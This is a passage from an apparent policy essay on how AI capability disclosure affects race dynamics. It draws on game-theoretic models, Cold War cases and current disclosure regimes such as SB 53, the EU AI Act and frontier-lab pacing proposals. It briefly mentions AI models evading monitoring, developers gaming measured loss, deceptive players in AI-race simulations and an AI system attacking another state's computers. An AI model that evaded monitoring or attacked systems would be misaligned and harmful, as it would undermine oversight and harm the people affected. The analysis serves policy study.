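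Both studies also contradict the assumption, made in nearly all the disclosure models, that everyone starts with the correct prior. If everyone did, news could not shift beliefs on average. These firms were wrong in the same direction, so accurate information changed their average belief and therefore their average plan.

When beliefs were unbiased, publication left average speed in the linear race unchanged, whether speeds were complements or substitutes. But suppose a developer underestimates its rival's speed by 1. When it learns the truth, it speeds up by 0.5 if b = 0.5 and slows down by 0.5 if b = −0.5. So when beliefs are biased, the direction of interaction affects average speed as well as the reaction to each announcement. A regulator might therefore first need to find out whether developers currently overestimate or underestimate one another, and the earlier checklist of conditions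 would need to include this.

The numbers may not apply to AI developers. The firms surveyed mostly buy AI rather than build it, and thousands can adopt it at once without any of them losing a race. Both studies also measured plans, not spending.

### Four historical cases

States have also misjudged their rivals, sometimes in the opposite direction. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, arranged by whether capabilities were public and how far behind the laggard seemed.

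| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | The missile gap: high risk |
| **Public capabilities** | The space race after Sputnik: high risk | The Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race of the late 1950s fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' argument that making capabilities public makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of them by 1959, and the United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have raced if the Soviets had backed up their claims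 with proof.

That is an odd example of a laggard, because the United States was ahead. It shows the effect of a mistaken belief, whereas the model's private setting assumes that each side knows the true distribution of its rival's capability. The build-up was also a competition over the number of missiles, and Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish races for new technology from competitions to accumulate existing weapons.

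The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, on a rocket its engineers had developed as an intercontinental missile. The same two rivals therefore provide examples of both a small public gap and a large private one at the same time. President Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite programme a higher priority after the launch, and the first American satellite followed four months later. We can infer from this that the programme sped up, but not how much safety it gave up.

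The other two cases have different problems. South Africa began a secret nuclear weapons programme in 1971, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990, without setting off a race. But it was not close behind a capable leader, and the rivals that failed to react did not know they were behind it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states without nuclear weapons have refrained from building them, and the nuclear powers' large lead is public knowledge. But the treaty also gives states access to civilian nuclear technology, and breaking it risks retaliation. Those incentives could produce restraint even if nobody knew the exact gap.

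The comparison has only one case in each cell, and the technology, the countries and their enmity all change from case to case, so it can't separate the effect of information from the effects of other factors. It therefore illustrates the model but doesn't test it. Even four perfect cases wouldn't show whether publicity is safer on average, because that depends on how often races are close.

### Who hears what under actual rules

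Actual disclosure rules are more selective than a choice between keeping all capabilities private and making them all public. Two of the most important are already law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

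Two others are less formal. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's data on one measure of progress and discussed how developers could use such measures to slow down together (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents.

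| Rule | What rivals can learn | What goes to a narrower audience | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks; reports on newly deployed frontier models | Risks from internal use and critical safety incidents, to California's emergency office | Reports by deployment; internal risks normally every three months; incidents within 15 days |
| EU duties | Which models the Commission classes as posing systemic risk; summaries of training data | Notice of crossing a computing threshold, technical documentation and serious incidents, to regulators | Notice within two weeks; incidents without undue delay |
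| Anthropic's proposal | Trends in training loss and other measures of progress | More detailed data, if developers share them or admit evaluators | After training, with no legal deadline |
| US–China channel | Whatever one government tells the other | The other government | After an incident |

### California: mostly confidential warnings

SB 53 provides for both public and confidential disclosure. The confidential disclosures correspond to the compulsory private warnings in Ding's model, where defenders learn of a hazard and the rival does not. Such warnings lowered accident risk in Ding's example, so the model predicts that SB 53's confidential disclosures make the race safer.

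That prediction depends on how much a report reduces risk, which nobody has measured. The defenders in Ding's model can repair the flaws they hear about. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to other authorities, but it can't fix an AI model or patch the software that the model might attack. If nobody acts on a report, its main benefit disappears. From 2027, the office must also publish an annual summary of incidents, but the summary will be anonymised and aggregated, so rivals should learn little from it about who is ahead.

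The public half is closer to the models in which developers share evidence of danger. Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment when they deploy a new frontier model, though they may redact trade secrets and some security information. A developer that finds a problem and shelves the model doesn't have to publish one, so rivals see results for models that were released but not the discouraging results that stopped other releases. In the investment race of Bobtcheff and colleagues, hiding such exits made the remaining competitor wait longer before investing, so this gap need not make the race more dangerous. The effect depends on whether developers would respond to a rival's silence by running more tests of their own, which also hasn't been measured.

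The law also covers fewer models than its name suggests. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. If the law's method of counting also puts those models below the threshold, the duty to publish a report on each new model does not apply to them.

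### The EU: a private race with an informed regulator

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The threshold is normally 10²⁵ operations used in training. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that build products on the model receive some documentation, but most of the detailed evidence goes only to regulators.

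The private version of the safety race fits best because rivals learn little new, so the model predicts that disclosure itself will have almost no effect. Any reduction in risk must come from the regulator's actions, for which the deployment example is a better guide. In that example, a penalty of more than half the prize for deploying a dangerous system was enough to rule out joint deployment when the two developers had conflicting evidence of danger.

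The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, 3% of turnover exceeds half the value of a release only if the release is worth less than 6% of a year's turnover, and a successful frontier model is probably worth far more. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, which could cost the developer much more than a fine. But neither penalty applies automatically when a model turns out to be dangerous. The prediction is therefore a safer race if the expected penalty is large enough, but the size of that penalty relative to what developers gain by releasing has not been measured.

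### Anthropic's proposal: watching speed

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the history of his company's *pretraining loss* in November. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that no developer cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

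This is very close to Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, in which developers advance no faster than safety research. It also reveals the right kind of information. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. A slope shows how fast a developer is moving, which is an action, whereas a comparable level would show how far it has got, which in the safety race is much closer to its type.

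Loss misses reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Oaoage reproduces figures showing that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. A developer could race through reinforcement learning while its loss curve stayed flat. Loss can also overstate a model's relative capability. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss could push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous, and that developers could change their measured loss by altering their training data or the format of the test.

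Anthropic wants to track several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, which would make it harder to race in secret. But if rivals can compare capability scores, they also learn who is ahead, which can raise or lower the risk in the static safety race.

One way round this is to show the details only to outsiders who aren't competitors. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on AI-led research, the oversight of AI agents and its use of computing power, and said it planned to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wants legislation to include such embedded evaluators and a limit on the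 speed of AI-driven AI research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this works in practice. The evaluators saw confidential evidence and could publish their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This fits the logic of a confidential channel, although the motive may differ from the one in Ding's model. A rival might speed up because it learns that Anthropic is ahead or because it learns how to do something, and we can't tell from the redactions which of these the company feared.

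Confidential checks matter more if developers' public statements are unreliable. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports the impressions of facilitators who had run 43 role-playing games about AI races. Players running companies generally stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally, and deception was common even after agreements to slow down. Theft of models and algorithms was also among the most frequent events, so information that players meant to keep private often leaked. Although these are facilitators' recollections of games rather than results from a controlled experiment, they are a reason to doubt the common assumption that a developer can stay silent but can't mislead.

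Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that Anthropic's proposal would make the race safer, as long as the hazard is high enough for developers to benefit from joint restraint and they detect racing soon enough. Nobody has measured the hazard or the tolerable delay, but existing reports give some idea of the actual delay. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's August 2026 report described the situation as of 15 July, about a month earlier. The report included an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

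With the illustrative numbers used earlier and time measured in years, the maximum delay is 33 days at a hazard of 0.6, so a monthly lag would only just be short enough. At a hazard of 0.9, the maximum is more than seven months.

### The US–China channel: telling the rival directly

In Ding's model, an incident channel between governments has the least favourable audience, because the government receiving the warning is also the rival. A warning lowers accident risk when defenders act on it, but raises that risk through the rival's pursuit. It therefore only raises the risk unless the rival government also acts to reduce the danger, for example by recognising and fixing the same fault in its own country's systems.

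The evidence is also about a common danger, so the deployment example applies too. In that example, sharing test results lowered the risk only if both developers held back after conflicting results. In the models, the effect of this channel could therefore be positive or negative, depending on how strongly an incident suggests that the country reporting it is ahead and on what each government expects the other to do after a worrying report.

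If reporting through a channel is voluntary, a government that thinks an incident would reveal its lead also has a reason to stay silent, just as Ding's advanced developers warn less often than the others. A channel could still help in a way these models leave out. One government could use it to explain that an AI system's attack on the other's computers was an accident, before the other responds to it as a hostile act.
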